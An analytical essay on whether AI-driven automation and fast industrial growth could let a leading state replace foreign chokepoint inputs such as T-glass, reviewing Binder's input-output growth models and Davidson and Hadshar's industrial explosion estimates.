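# How fast AI-driven automation could let a leading state replace foreign industrial inputs

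## What it means to replace a foreign input

Modern industry depends on foreign inputs, meaning the materials, components, machines and services that a country needs for its own production and gets from abroad. McKinsey's *The future of AI and trade* gives the example of a data centre in Virginia, which relies on chips from Taiwan, lithography machines (which print the circuit patterns on chips) from the Netherlands, memory from South Korea, turbines from Mexico and copper from Chile. The leader here is the state with the most capable AI systems and the means to deploy them at scale. Its suppliers can threaten to withhold inputs, which gives it some reason not to coerce them. A few researchers now argue that AI able to do human work would let the leader rebuild the missing industries at home, perhaps within years. If they are right, this restraint would last only until those industries were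 rebuilt.

Chipmakers struggle to do without T-glass, a very thin glass cloth that hardly expands when it gets hot. It sits in the core of the substrate, the layer between a chip and its circuit board, and keeps large, hot chip packages flat. According to Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains*, every advanced AI chip package contains it, and one Japanese firm, Nittobo, controls about 90% of the world's supply. Estimates from the market research firm Prismark, reported in ZDNet Korea's *프리스마크 "日닛토보 T-글래스 공급부족 갈수록 커진다"*, imply a share of roughly 60%, with Nittobo's capacity at 500,000 square metres and that of four Taiwanese and Chinese rivals at 300,000 to 350,000 combined. The difference may be due to quality, since Nvidia, Google and Amazon have so far wanted only Nittobo's cloth.

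T-glass is scarce because demand from AI chips has outgrown production capacity, not because anyone has cut off the supply. The shortage still gives a fair idea of what an American replacement would involve. A US producer would have to build electric furnaces that run at 1,600 to 1,700°C, work out a glass composition that Nittobo keeps secret, spin the melt into yarn and weave the yarn without defects. Chipmakers would then have to test the cloth at length, because they cannot repair it once it is inside a package. Even Nittobo, which already has this expertise, does not expect the new supply from its Fukushima plant before mid-2027. Li (2026), in *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*, reports a further investment of about $127 million, which should bring capacity to 3.6 times its fiscal 2025 level by fiscal 2029. That is a small sum for customers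 the size of Nvidia, so money can hardly be the main obstacle.

### Replacement time

Replacement time is the time from the decision to replace a foreign input until domestic supply, or a working substitute, meets essential demand at a bearable cost. Because it is measured from the decision, a state that starts early may be most of the way through it when foreign supply is cut off. Essential demand is usually smaller than peacetime demand. For example, phones and data centres both use T-glass, and in a crisis a government could let phone makers go short to keep data centres supplied. Whether a cost is bearable is a matter of judgement, and a defence ministry will accept prices that would ruin a phone maker.

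A stockpile postpones a shortage but does not replace the foreign input. If a country has one year's supply of cloth when imports stop, and a domestic plant takes three years to start producing, the country will still go two years without cloth.

Using less of an input and making do with fewer or worse products does not count as replacing it. Apple has discussed using a cheaper, less advanced cloth as a stopgap, according to MacRumors' *Apple Struggling With Key Material Shortage as AI Chips Drain Supply* (2026), which relays reporting by Nikkei Asia. That cloth would need extensive testing and would do little to ease the shortage for products due in 2026. It would count as a replacement if it worked just as well, but not if it led to fewer or worse chips.

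A buyer can also look for a friendlier foreign supplier. Apple has approached smaller Chinese producers, including Grace Fabric Technology, and has asked a Japanese customer of Nittobo's to help them improve their quality. Any reliable seller would solve Apple's problem, but the US government would see the switch as replacing dependence on an ally with dependence on a rival. Switching from a rival to an ally may be all a state needs in practice, but the input is still foreign, and the new supplier gains whatever leverage the old one had.

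Finally, a country can produce a small amount domestically, whatever the cost. Several Taiwanese and Chinese firms already make something like T-glass, but Tom's Hardware reports that their yields (the usable share of what they produce) are too low for them to enter the market in earnest. A first domestic sample is therefore weak evidence of replacement, because it shows that production is possible but gives little indication of when output will be large, reliable and cheap enough to matter.

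An economy that had replaced every foreign product would have reached autarky, the ability to run without imports. Autarky is a matter of degree, product by product, and the leading state would not need all of it. It could keep importing coffee, for example, but would need to replace the chokepoints, the products or production steps with so few suppliers that one state or firm can withhold them.

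### Why slow adjustment gives suppliers power

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that trade strengthens a state in two ways. It directly supplies goods the state can use, and it gives the state power over any partner that would suffer if the trade stopped. Hirschman called the second of these the influence effect. Its strength depends on how much the partner gains from the trade and on how long and painful its adjustment would be. A partner that could find another source in a few weeks has little to fear, however large the trade. Hirschman's main case was Germany in the 1930s, which bought so much from its south-eastern neighbours that they could not easily have sold their goods elsewhere. A seller whose product is hard to replace has the same kind of influence over its buyers.

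Hardly anyone noticed the book when it came out. Eichengreen, an economic historian, recalls that it received one brief summary in a political science journal, and says governments' renewed use of trade as a weapon has revived interest in it.

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye supplied the usual terms in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). Sensitivity is the harm a cut-off does before the state adjusts, and vulnerability is the harm that remains afterward. If two countries import the same share of their oil, a sudden embargo hurts both equally at first, so they are equally sensitive. If one can turn to its own oilfields at moderate expense and the other has no alternative, only the second is badly vulnerable.

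The T-glass shortage has so far mostly revealed sensitivity. Prices have risen 20 to 30%, and buyers of copper-clad laminate, a board material that contains the cloth, now wait more than 20 weeks, up from the usual 8 to 10. How vulnerable the buyers are depends on whether the new furnaces and rival producers can fill the gap, which won't be clear for some years.

The argument is that AI would reduce the leader's vulnerability by shortening the time it needs to adjust to losing an import. AI would not obviously make the leader less sensitive, because a packaging plant that runs out of cloth stops work in the same week with or without clever software. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a self-described speculative essay, gives a toy example. A leader with over half of world output suddenly stops trading, and output everywhere falls to a third of its previous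 level. The leader still has over half of the total, and fast growth soon makes up its loss. Forethought thinks it more likely that the leader would decouple gradually, so that its output never fell but grew more slowly for a time. In Keohane and Nye's terms, the leader would reduce its vulnerability without suffering the losses that its sensitivity would cause in a sudden cutoff. Both scenarios assume that the leader can recreate what it used to import fast enough to keep up with its general growth.

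### What money can and cannot hurry

A project's critical path is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, and it sets the shortest possible completion time. Suppose a country builds a T-glass plant (the figures here are invented). The building takes 10 months and the furnace another 4. Engineers then need 12 months of trial melts before the yarn comes out evenly, and chipmakers need 9 months to test the finished cloth. Together these steps take 35 months. Meanwhile, another team spends 8 months buying looms and training weavers.

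Doubling the weaving team's budget would not bring the opening forward, because the looms have no good yarn until month 26. Doubling the number of builders might help. If they finish in 6 months, the whole project takes 31 months. Extra furnaces would let the engineers try several recipes at once, which might save a few more months. The chipmakers' tests are harder to speed up, because part of their purpose is to see how a package behaves after many rounds of heating and cooling.

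Nittobo's expansion looks much like this. The firm has outsourced some of its weaving to Nanya, one of its biggest competitors, which should weave about a fifth of Nittobo's cloth by 2027. Adding furnaces and the skill to run them has been slower.

AI would save the most time where people now spend it on thinking. A model that predicted the right recipe sooner would reduce the number of trial melts, but each remaining melt would take as long as it does now. As one step gets shorter, the others make up more of the total time, so the first few improvements tend to save the most.

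### The inputs that matter most

The three most important classes of input for the leading state are chipmaking, materials and machinery. Chipmaking covers fabs (the factories that make chips) and their equipment, above all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. Materials are minerals and refined metals, for which a country may lack the ore, the refineries or both. Machinery includes the turbines, transformers, machine tools and robot parts that other factories need, among them any new fabs or refineries.

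### The argument in five premises

Forethought's essay makes part of the case that AI could free the leading state from its foreign suppliers, and *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) makes another part. Binder uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, and he asks how fast an economy could grow once it had such workers. He focuses mostly on total output rather than any one import. The reasoning needs five premises to apply to foreign inputs.

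1. AI can supply the missing know-how. For T-glass, it would have to recover a composition and a melting method that rivals have struggled to copy. The premise is false if the knowledge is mostly tacit, meaning that workers and firms have the skill but have never written it down, and if the only way to regain it is to run real equipment and fail for years. China is the obvious counter-case. The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026) points out that Chinese firms remain several generations behind in advanced lithography despite enormous and sustained investment. This is good evidence that money and planning are not enough. It is weaker evidence about AI, since China did most of that work without AI of the kind the premise supposes.

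2. Machines can supply the labour. Binder reasons that an AI able to do every remote job could also steer a robot, and he notes that people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s. The premise is false if some steps still need human hands and too few people can do them. Binder's answer is that workers displaced from other tasks would fill in: if people had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of them. That works if a displaced bookkeeper can learn the remaining tasks quickly. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, is more cautious and expects the large gains to wait until AI has taken over the vast majority of such weak links.

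3. Capital can then reproduce quickly. Once machines do all the work, growth depends on how fast factories and machines can make more factories and machines. This is the starting point of *The AI industrial explosion*, Binder's more technical series on the subject, and he thinks that output could double roughly every year. The premise is false if new plants take many years to come into use whatever anyone spends on them. It is also false if the machines that make machines need the very input that has gone missing. That is not far-fetched. AI runs on chips, and the advanced ones need T-glass, so a leader that lost its supply of the cloth would have to replace it with a stock of computers that it could no longer easily enlarge.

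4. No physical or legal limit holds back the specific inputs that matter. A country may have no workable ore, a chemical process may take a fixed time, or a court may stop a mine. Binder believes that there are minerals enough for economies far larger than today's, which may be true of the total without being true of each mineral in each country. One reader of his series replied, after a quick calculation, that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy. Binder also expects regulation to slow the build-out but not to stop it, because the work would move to wherever the rules allowed. This is some comfort to the leader if a refinery moves from one American state to the next. If it moves to Chile, the leader has a new foreign supplier.

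5. The leader can finish before its suppliers respond. They might impose an embargo early, while the leader still needs them, or copy its technology, or threaten force. A comment on the version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* at the discussion forum LessWrong makes the condition explicit: even a small nation could outgrow everyone else with a long enough head start, provided that the others neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong trade embargo. Forethought worries more about copying, which it thinks the leader could prevent only with a large and well-coordinated effort. The premise is false if suppliers notice what is happening and act together in time. They probably would notice, since fabs and refineries are hard to hide.

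The leader needs know-how, labour, capital and the absence of a hard limit for every input that a supplier could do serious harm by withholding, but not for every product. If even one of these conditions fails for one such input, its supplier can still put pressure on the leader. How quickly suppliers respond determines how long the leader has to replace these inputs. A leader that needed 15 years instead of 5 might still come close to autarky, but it would have to stay on tolerable terms with its suppliers for all 15.

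## The case that an automated economy could double every year

The claim that capital can reproduce quickly is backed by more arithmetic than the other four premises. Today a firm that builds a second factory has to find people to run it. If robots and AI could do all the work, factories could produce their own workers as well as machines, and several researchers think the stock of factories, machines and power stations could then double in roughly a year.

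### AI-directed workers, then robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examine this idea in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They expect AI to automate desk work first, because more data exists on how people do it and it avoids the frictions of the physical world. Physical production would then speed up in three stages.

To begin with, AI would direct human workers. Someone on a building site might wear a phone with a camera and microphone, so that an AI system could watch the job and give advice as it went along. Other systems would improve the processes of whole factories and keep the many trades on a large project in step. None of this needs new robots, so it could start early. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it would raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three gains:

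- Each worker produces about twice as much. The best workers in a firm now produce 1.5 to 2 times the average.
- Organisations become about three times as productive, since that is roughly how far top firms are ahead of the average firm.
- The number of manual workers doubles, as people leave desk jobs that AI has taken over.

The product is 12, which they round to 10.

That is probably too high. The gains overlap, since good firms are good partly because they hire good workers. Former office workers also need machines to work with, and at this stage nobody has built the extra machines. Binder's technical series gives a much lower figure for the gain from good management. In official US statistics, a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry makes about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant, and Binder estimates that AI could close about a third of that gap. That would be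 a gain of about 17%, far below Davidson and Hadshar's threefold gain, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

Robots and other machines would then replace human manual labor. Davidson and Hadshar picture a network of factories that together make every part of every machine in the network, rather than a single robot that builds a copy of itself. Eventually the machines would become microscopic, since small things can copy themselves faster than large ones, as bacteria do. A leader that wanted to replace its imports within a few years would rely on the robot factories, so how quickly those could double matters most here.

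### Two quick estimates

The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how fast it could double with today's physical technology and all the AI needed to run it.

One way to estimate the growth rate is to compare what American manufacturing produces with the capital it uses. In 2022 the sector added $2.6 trillion of value (its sales minus what it bought from other firms) with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, it would take about two years to add as much value as its capital is worth. The note gives both figures in billions instead of trillions, which must be a slip but doesn't change the ratio. Opportimes (2026), using Commerce Department data, puts the sector's value added in 2022 at $2,650 billion. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, using Bureau of Economic Analysis figures, shows that the accommodation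 industry alone held $579 billion of fixed assets that year, far more than the $5.4 billion the note gives for all of manufacturing.

They then adjust the two-year estimate. Complex factories often take more than a year to build and robots cost money, which would lengthen it, but automated plants can run all night, and AI managers might get two to four times as much out of the same equipment. These adjustments bring the estimate to a year or less, and most of the reduction comes from the assumption about AI managers.

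The other way to estimate the doubling time is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at the pace of a very productive person might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this estimate to between one and two years to account for building factories. The $100,000 includes only a small part of a factory's cost, because that cost is now spread over perhaps ten years of production, but a robot population that doubled every five months would need new factories within weeks. They then shorten the estimate to about a year, because AI would do the design and management that now make up part of a robot's price. They put less weight on this method than on the comparison of output with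 capital.

It is hard to tell how firmly they hold the one-year figure. Their main text gives an initial doubling time "on the order of a year", while the appendix ends with "a few years". They mention that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years when demand was strong.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a similar estimate, that output could double every few years or even every few months. In their worked example, automated factories can build an equal number of new factories in two years. Three-quarters of them build factories and the rest make other goods, so the number of factories grows by 75% every two years and doubles in about two and a half years. The two-year build time is an assumption based on the one to three years that builders now need for a power station or a high-tech factory.

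These are not separate confirmations of Binder's result. Davidson and Hadshar credit the idea of comparing factories' output with their capital to Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt, who did early work on Binder's project. They also thank Moorhouse for his comments.

### What an input-output table adds

Doubling the number of factories also requires expanding the power stations, mines and railways that serve them, and some of these are very expensive. In Binder's data, producing electricity takes more than $7 of capital for each dollar of yearly output.

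His model covers the whole chain. It uses the US government's input-output table for 2017, which he divides into 398 industries. Each column lists what an industry needs to produce a dollar's worth of output. For aluminium smelting, that includes electricity, ore and machining. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder recounts that Leontief used it in 1945 to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points, and that military planners later used the method to study how fast industry could return to war production. That record is impressive, but a five-year projection is easier for a fairly ordinary economy than for one that grows many times over.

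The calculation needs three matrices, or grids of numbers, and a list of outputs:

- A contains the inputs that each industry uses up, in dollars per dollar of its output.
- B contains the capital that each industry needs, also per dollar of yearly output, broken down by the kind of product it consists of (buildings, machine tools, lorries and so on).
- D contains the part of that capital that wears out each year.
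- x is the list of how much each industry produces in a year.

Suppose for the moment that nobody consumes anything and that the country does not trade. Output then has three uses. Industries use up Ax as inputs and Dx to replace worn-out equipment, and the rest becomes new capital. If every industry grows at the same rate g, the economy has to add g times its existing capital each year, which is gBx. The balance is therefore

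(I − A − D)x = gBx

where I is the identity matrix, which simply leaves x as it is. The left side is what remains of each product after the year's running needs, and the right side is how much of it the economy must install to keep growing at g. Solving the equation means finding a growth rate and a mix of industries for which the two sides match for all 398 products at once. A standard theorem, due to Perron and Frobenius, guarantees that there is only one such mix in which every industry has positive output.

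The growth rate g of the balanced mix is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate the economy can sustain. In this mix, nothing piles up unused. If an economy has too many steelworks and too few makers of machine tools, steel piles up and the shortage of machine tools limits growth.

There is also a short proof. The same matrices determine a set of prices at which a dollar of capital earns the same return, g, in every industry. At those prices, the year's surplus is worth at most g times the capital that produced it, whatever mix of goods a planner chooses, so the total value of capital cannot grow faster than g. One industry can grow faster for a while, but only if others grow more slowly than g.

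B covers 398 industries, but the official capital figures behind it cover only about 70 broad groups, so each industry is given its group's ratio of capital to output. In the model, a maker of lithography machines therefore needs as much capital per dollar of sales as a maker of tractors. This has little effect on the estimated growth of the whole economy, but it makes the model unreliable for any one specialised product.

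### A one-sector example

With a single industry the matrices shrink to ordinary numbers. Suppose that each dollar of output uses up $0.50 of inputs and wears out $0.06 of equipment, and that producing a dollar's worth a year takes $0.70 of capital. If all of the surplus becomes new capital, then

g = (1 − 0.50 − 0.06) / 0.70 = 0.44 / 0.70 = 0.63 a year

and the doubling time is 0.69 / 0.63, or 1.1 years. These are round numbers, but the answer is close to Binder's result for the United States when labour costs nothing, which is 0.61 a year.

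The surplus of 44 cents is large compared with the growth of any real economy. Today most of it goes to people as wages and profits, and they spend most of that on consumption. Binder notes that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most investment replaces what has worn out. Investing much more would achieve little, because there would be nobody to staff the new factories. In his account, automation speeds up growth mainly by making it worthwhile to reinvest the surplus, even if machines get no better at making machines.

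### Construction lags

The example assumes that new capital starts work at once. In reality, investors paid for a factory that opens today some time ago, out of the output of a smaller economy. If the lag is L years and the economy grows at rate g, it was then smaller by a factor of e^(−gL). The amount of new capital coming into use is smaller by the same factor, so

g = 0.63e^(−gL)

The growth rate, g, appears on both sides of the equation because a delay reduces growth more when everything else is growing quickly. One can solve the equation by guessing a value for g, calculating the right side and adjusting the guess until both sides are equal. With a lag of half a year, g falls to 0.49 and the economy doubles in about 1.4 years. With a two-year lag, g is 0.33 and doubling takes about 2.1 years. Even a five-year lag would allow a doubling every 3.2 years.

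Long lags also reduce the benefit of better machines. With no lag, machines that produced twice as much would halve the doubling time, from 1.1 years to a little over six months. With a two-year lag, they would cut it only from 2.1 years to 1.4. An economy that already has excellent machines can therefore gain more by building faster than by improving the machines further.

Builders completed Tesla's car plant in Shanghai in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish a large plant in three to six months. He also points out that builders pay for materials as they go, so the average lag between spending a dollar and finishing the plant is only about half the construction time. His main results assume a lag of six months for buildings and other structures, which would fit a construction time of about a year, and one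 month for equipment. A car plant is a fairly easy case, however, because its machines do familiar work and can start soon after they arrive.

### Results for a mature automated economy

Binder's calculation is more cautious than the free-labour figure suggests, because it includes the cost of robots and computers. Each physical job needs a share of a robot body, which he prices at $30,000. Every job needs computing power, for which he uses Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of what it takes to match a human brain. On Carlsmith's central figure, one server could replace more than 100 workers, but the plausible range around that figure spans four orders of magnitude.

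The growth rate also depends on how many hours a week the plants run. "Emergency" in the table below refers to a Census Bureau survey in which firms report how much they could produce in a national emergency. "All week" means 168 hours with no stoppages, a theoretical maximum. Binder expects an automated economy to operate between the two.

| What the calculation includes | Hours | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
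|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | As today | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
| Robots and computers at a price | As today | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
| Robots and computers at a price | Emergency | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| The same, with construction lags and costlier mining | Emergency | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| The same, with construction lags and costlier mining | All week | 0.95 | 9 months |

The last two rows are Binder's main results. In both, he doubles the capital required for mining to allow for poorer ores and scarcer fuel. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would grow more slowly, and he estimates that its doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

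He describes the cost of automated labour as unimportant, and says that even a tenfold increase would not significantly affect the growth rate. That seems a little overstated, given his own series. If robots were ten times as expensive, each job needed ten times as much computing, and plants ran today's hours, the doubling time would rise from 1.2 years to just over two. That is still very fast by historical standards, but the difference would matter to a leading state in a hurry.

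The result does not seem to be specific to the United States. Binder ran a simpler, 45-industry version of the model for 18 rich countries and found broadly similar growth rates. He could not find reliable data for China, but expects it to grow somewhat faster because its industry uses more labour and less capital.

All of these figures assume that the economy reinvests everything it makes. Binder calculates that if it reinvested half, output and the goods available to consumers would both double every 20 months. He expects rivalry to keep reinvestment high. If two countries of equal size could both grow at 0.80 a year, but one reinvested everything and the other only half, the first would have about twice the output of the second after two years.

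Some readers have doubted that there would be demand for so much output, since firms expand when they expect customers and people can only use so many cars. Output could grow a lot before reaching that limit. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But a tenfold increase is only a little more than three doublings. After that, growth at this pace would need another source of demand, most obviously an arms race.

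### Older and cheaper methods

These results also assume that every industry keeps using its 2017 methods, with robots replacing people. Binder relaxes this assumption in the third part of his series and estimates a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

The most convincing change to the model is to remove whatever exists only because people work there. A firm without staff doesn't need offices, canteens, payroll departments or driver's cabs. In a version of the model with separate lags for each industry, this change alone raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year. Those lags are optimistic, because they include no time for permits and assume that every kind of plant is built as fast as the fastest example on record.

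Binder also lets industries choose less durable equipment. At today's interest rates, it makes sense to buy a machine that lasts 30 years. In an economy that doubles every year, that machine would do nearly all of its work when it was a negligible part of the capital stock, so a cheaper one that wore out quickly would be the better buy. How much cheaper the equipment could be is largely guesswork, because the model's upper limits are estimates by Claude, Anthropic's AI system, and Binder says they are not based on measurements.

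Binder's strangest suggestion is to go back to old methods. Over the past 70 years manufacturers have replaced workers with machines, so each unit of output now takes more capital. With free labour, the US economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as that of 2017. A steel mill from 1947 might employ fifty people where a modern one employs five, but it needs less capital per ton, which makes it the better choice once robots are cheap. Binder lets his model use the cheapest production method from five different years for each of the 97 industries whose products he thinks are comparable across those years. Combined with his other changes, this brings the growth rate to between 1.69 and 1.84 a year. Old methods would work better for aluminium or electricity than for products that did not exist in 1947, which include most of what a chip factory uses.

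Technology better than today's might allow much higher speeds, a question Binder leaves to a fourth part. Based on how fast costs have fallen in other industries as production increased, Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the number of robots might double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. They take days or weeks as the shortest doubling time for machines, because fruit flies, which have brains, can double in number within days, and rats can do so in about six weeks. They add that any one kind of capital whose cost fell more slowly could hold back the rest. A leading state trying to replace its imports would have succeeded or failed long before such speeds became relevant.

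### Getting there from today's economy

The von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Compared with that mix, the American economy has far too many shops, offices and restaurants and far too few machine makers.

An example with invented figures shows why the change takes time. A country has power stations worth $200 billion, and its machine makers produce $10 billion of equipment a year. If all of that equipment went into new power stations, doubling them would take 20 years. Suppose instead that the machine makers first equip more machine shops. If each dollar of plant can produce a dollar of equipment a year, their output can grow at a continuous rate of 100% a year, and after three years it will reach about $200 billion a year, 20 times its starting level. They can then build the second set of power stations in one more year, so the first doubling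 of electricity takes four years, with no new electricity in the first three. The next doubling needs $400 billion of equipment, which the enlarged machine industry can supply in two years or less.

In the second part of his series, Binder solves the same kind of problem for 71 industries. He requires that consumption never fall below today's level and that all additional output come from domestic plants, while existing trade continues. He finds that the output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Electricity and other utilities are the last to double, because they are already large and need so much capital. He uses them as his measure of the whole economy, reasoning that everything else needs energy. The table shows how many years utilities take to double and quadruple with plants running at emergency levels.

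| Largest share of output reinvested | Construction lag | Years to double | Years to quadruple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 | 8.4 |
| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 | More than 10 |

Binder thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take roughly four to five years. In his summary for general readers, he says electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Lags slow growth more at this stage than in the mature economy, because the machine makers have to expand several times before the power stations can, and each expansion has to wait for the one before.

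Reinvesting more than about 70% of output would not speed up growth further, because there is a limit to how fast the industries that make capital goods can expand. Converting existing buildings and equipment would save at most a few months, since much of the surplus capital is occupied housing. But the process can start without a national effort. In a simplified version of the model, investors who put 13% of GDP into a separate automated sector each year double total output in about five years. Investing only 0.1% of GDP each year still doubles it in about twelve, because almost all of the growth comes from the sector reinvesting its own output.

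Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive in the early years, as investors bid against one another for machinery and construction workers. Idle factories would reopen, and more people might work in them than before. The number of robots would grow from almost none to about 20 million by the fourth year, and to hundreds of millions by the eighth.

### When the clock starts

Those years are counted from full automation, which has not happened yet. At the start of the model, AI can already do every job in production, engineers have finished developing the robots, and owners begin redirecting investment immediately. If full automation came in 2035, utilities would first double in about 2039 or 2040. Binder admits that the first robot factories might take longer than his lags allow, while builders were still learning the new methods. But he also thinks the economy might have partly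 shifted towards automation by then, which would save time.

No one knows when that will be. Binder wrote in August 2026 that current AI systems were not close to doing all the work people do, and that his attempts to automate his own job had failed. He treats 2030 and 2050 as equally open possibilities and calls a few years of slow adoption a rounding error next to that uncertainty. A few years may be negligible in a forecast of the century, but they could matter a great deal to a government that depends on a foreign supplier.

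Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. Binder argues that they are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and he accepts that they may be right. On his account, the disagreement is about technology, which his input-output tables cannot settle. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, similarly said that Binder's work showed an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was.

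The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticizes forecasts by Davidson and others that rely on theories in which growth comes from new ideas. It still predicts an intelligence explosion and a sharp acceleration of technical progress, but with growth orders of magnitude lower than in those forecasts. The criticism largely doesn't apply to Binder's calculation, which requires no new ideas once the robots exist.

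Some gains could arrive before full automation. If AI-directed human work raised output by even a fraction of what Davidson and Hadshar expect, it would help a leading state build its first replacement plants with its existing workforce. But if a state decides today to replace an import and is counting on robots to do it, its replacement time includes the wait for those robots.

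## Why fast overall growth may not replace one missing input

An economy can double in size and still lack something it used to import. Binder's growth rates apply to an economy that has every product it needs in the right proportions, but a leader that has lost a foreign supplier is short of at least one. How soon it recovers depends on how fast it can obtain that product again, which the growth of the rest of the economy predicts poorly.

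### How the growth models treat trade

In the first part of *The AI industrial explosion*, Binder works out how fast an autarky could grow. He sets the trade term in his equation to zero, so the economy he models already makes all its own chips, magnets and machine tools. This is a sensible way to find a maximum growth rate, but it skips the stage at which a real country would still be learning to make what it used to import.

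His model of the transition from today's economy holds net exports at their present level. This assumption favors the leader, because foreign supplies keep arriving throughout the transition. An embargo would cut off those supplies on the first day, before anyone had built plants to replace them.

One also cannot simply remove the imports from his matrix of inputs, because it comes from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's Use table, which counts imported and domestic products together. This is the right way to measure what a robot factory needs, since it needs the same bearings whether they are domestic or imported. But the matrix doesn't show which of those bearings would stop arriving if imports stopped.

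Some tables do separate countries. Haramboure, Guilhoto and colleagues (2022), in *Vulnerabilities in the Semiconductor Value Chain*, used one that covers 66 countries and 46 industries. It included chips in a broad information technology industry, so they separated them using more detailed figures from some countries and then added trade data. They list two drawbacks of such tables: how broadly they group industries and how they treat dependence on machinery. National accounts generally treat a machine as an investment rather than an input, so a chipmaker's reliance on Dutch lithography machines would not appear among its inputs. Binder's separate matrix for capital fills that gap, but it does not show where the machines came from.

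Each of his 398 industries covers many products. Suppose domestic firms in one industry sell $99 billion of goods a year, and a single foreign firm supplies another $1 billion of a part that all the best of those goods contain (the figures are invented). If output of every product doubles, the industry's total rises to $200 billion. If the domestic firms double their output of ordinary goods and the foreign part disappears, the total is $198 billion. The two outcomes look nearly the same in the table, although in the second nobody can make the best goods. Some real suppliers also dominate their markets. *Industrial Policy, International Spillovers, & Semiconductors*, a set of economics slides, puts the market shares of ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC at over 90% in specific segments, and describes them as only the best-known examples.

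In the model, scarce metals raise costs. Binder estimates that an economy five times as large would need four times as much mining capital per tonne of dysprosium, a rare earth used in heat-resistant magnets, because miners would have to dig up large amounts of other, unwanted rare earths. A growing economy can pay that cost. But if the main producer bans exports, there may be no dysprosium to buy at any price for some time.

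### A worked example

A simple formula shows how much a small input can matter. Let K be domestic capacity and M the supply of an imported input, both equal to 1 at the start. Output is

Y = 1 / (0.95/K + 0.05/M)

which also starts at 1. The import makes up 5% of the cost of production.

Suppose first that the import keeps arriving but never increases. After three doublings of domestic capacity, K is 8 and output is 5.9. The fixed supply of the import has kept output below the 8 it would otherwise have reached, but growth has still been very fast.

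Suppose that the suppliers cut M by 90% at the start. Output falls to 0.69, and doubling domestic capacity raises it only to 1.03, about where it was before the cut. After three doublings, with K at 8, output is 1.6. With imports intact, the economy would reach that level with K below 1.7, so the embargo has cancelled the effect of more than two of the three doublings. Even unlimited domestic capacity could not raise output above 2.

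Growing first and provoking the suppliers later does not solve this problem, because the suppliers' leverage increases if the leader grows without building its own source of the input. A 90% cut in the import reduces output by 31% when K is 1 but by 73% when K is 8, because each unit of the import then supports much more production.

The leader should therefore put its effort into the missing input itself. With domestic capacity (K) at 8 and the supply of the missing input (M) at 0.1, doubling K again would raise output by about 11%, while doubling M would raise it by 68%. Fast overall growth still helps, because a richer economy can spare more engineers and machines for the problem. How much they help depends on how far they can shorten that industry's critical path.

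### When substitution is easier

The formula assumes that producers find it fairly hard to do without the import. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when producers can more easily use more of one input as another becomes scarce. An elasticity of zero means a fixed recipe, like four wheels to a car. The formula above has an elasticity of 0.5. For other values, written σ, it becomes

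Y = (0.95Kʳ + 0.05Mʳ)^(1/r), with r = 1 − 1/σ

except when σ is exactly 1, where it turns into Y = K^0.95 × M^0.05. The table gives output for four elasticities.

| Elasticity | Import unchanged, K = 8 | Import cut by 90%, K = 1 | Import cut by 90%, K = 2 | Import cut by 90%, K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 5.9 | 0.69 | 1.03 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 7.2 | 0.89 | 1.7 | 6.4 |
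| 2 | 7.5 | 0.93 | 1.8 | 7.3 |

At an elasticity of 1 or more, losing the import does little harm and growth soon makes up for it, but at 0.25 the loss is disastrous and further domestic growth barely helps. The outcome therefore depends on the elasticity, which varies by product and which nobody has measured for most chokepoints, so the example does not prove that losing one input would stop the leader.

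The elasticity can also rise over time. A factory that runs out of a part this week can do very little, but in five years its engineers may have redesigned the product to work without that part. AI might speed up the redesign, but testing the new product would still take time, as with Apple's cheaper glass cloth.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, a chip shortage slowed the production of cars and consumer electronics, causing billions of dollars in lost output, according to ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026). Chips were a small input to much larger industries, but carmakers could not make up for the shortage with more of the factories, steel and workers they already had.

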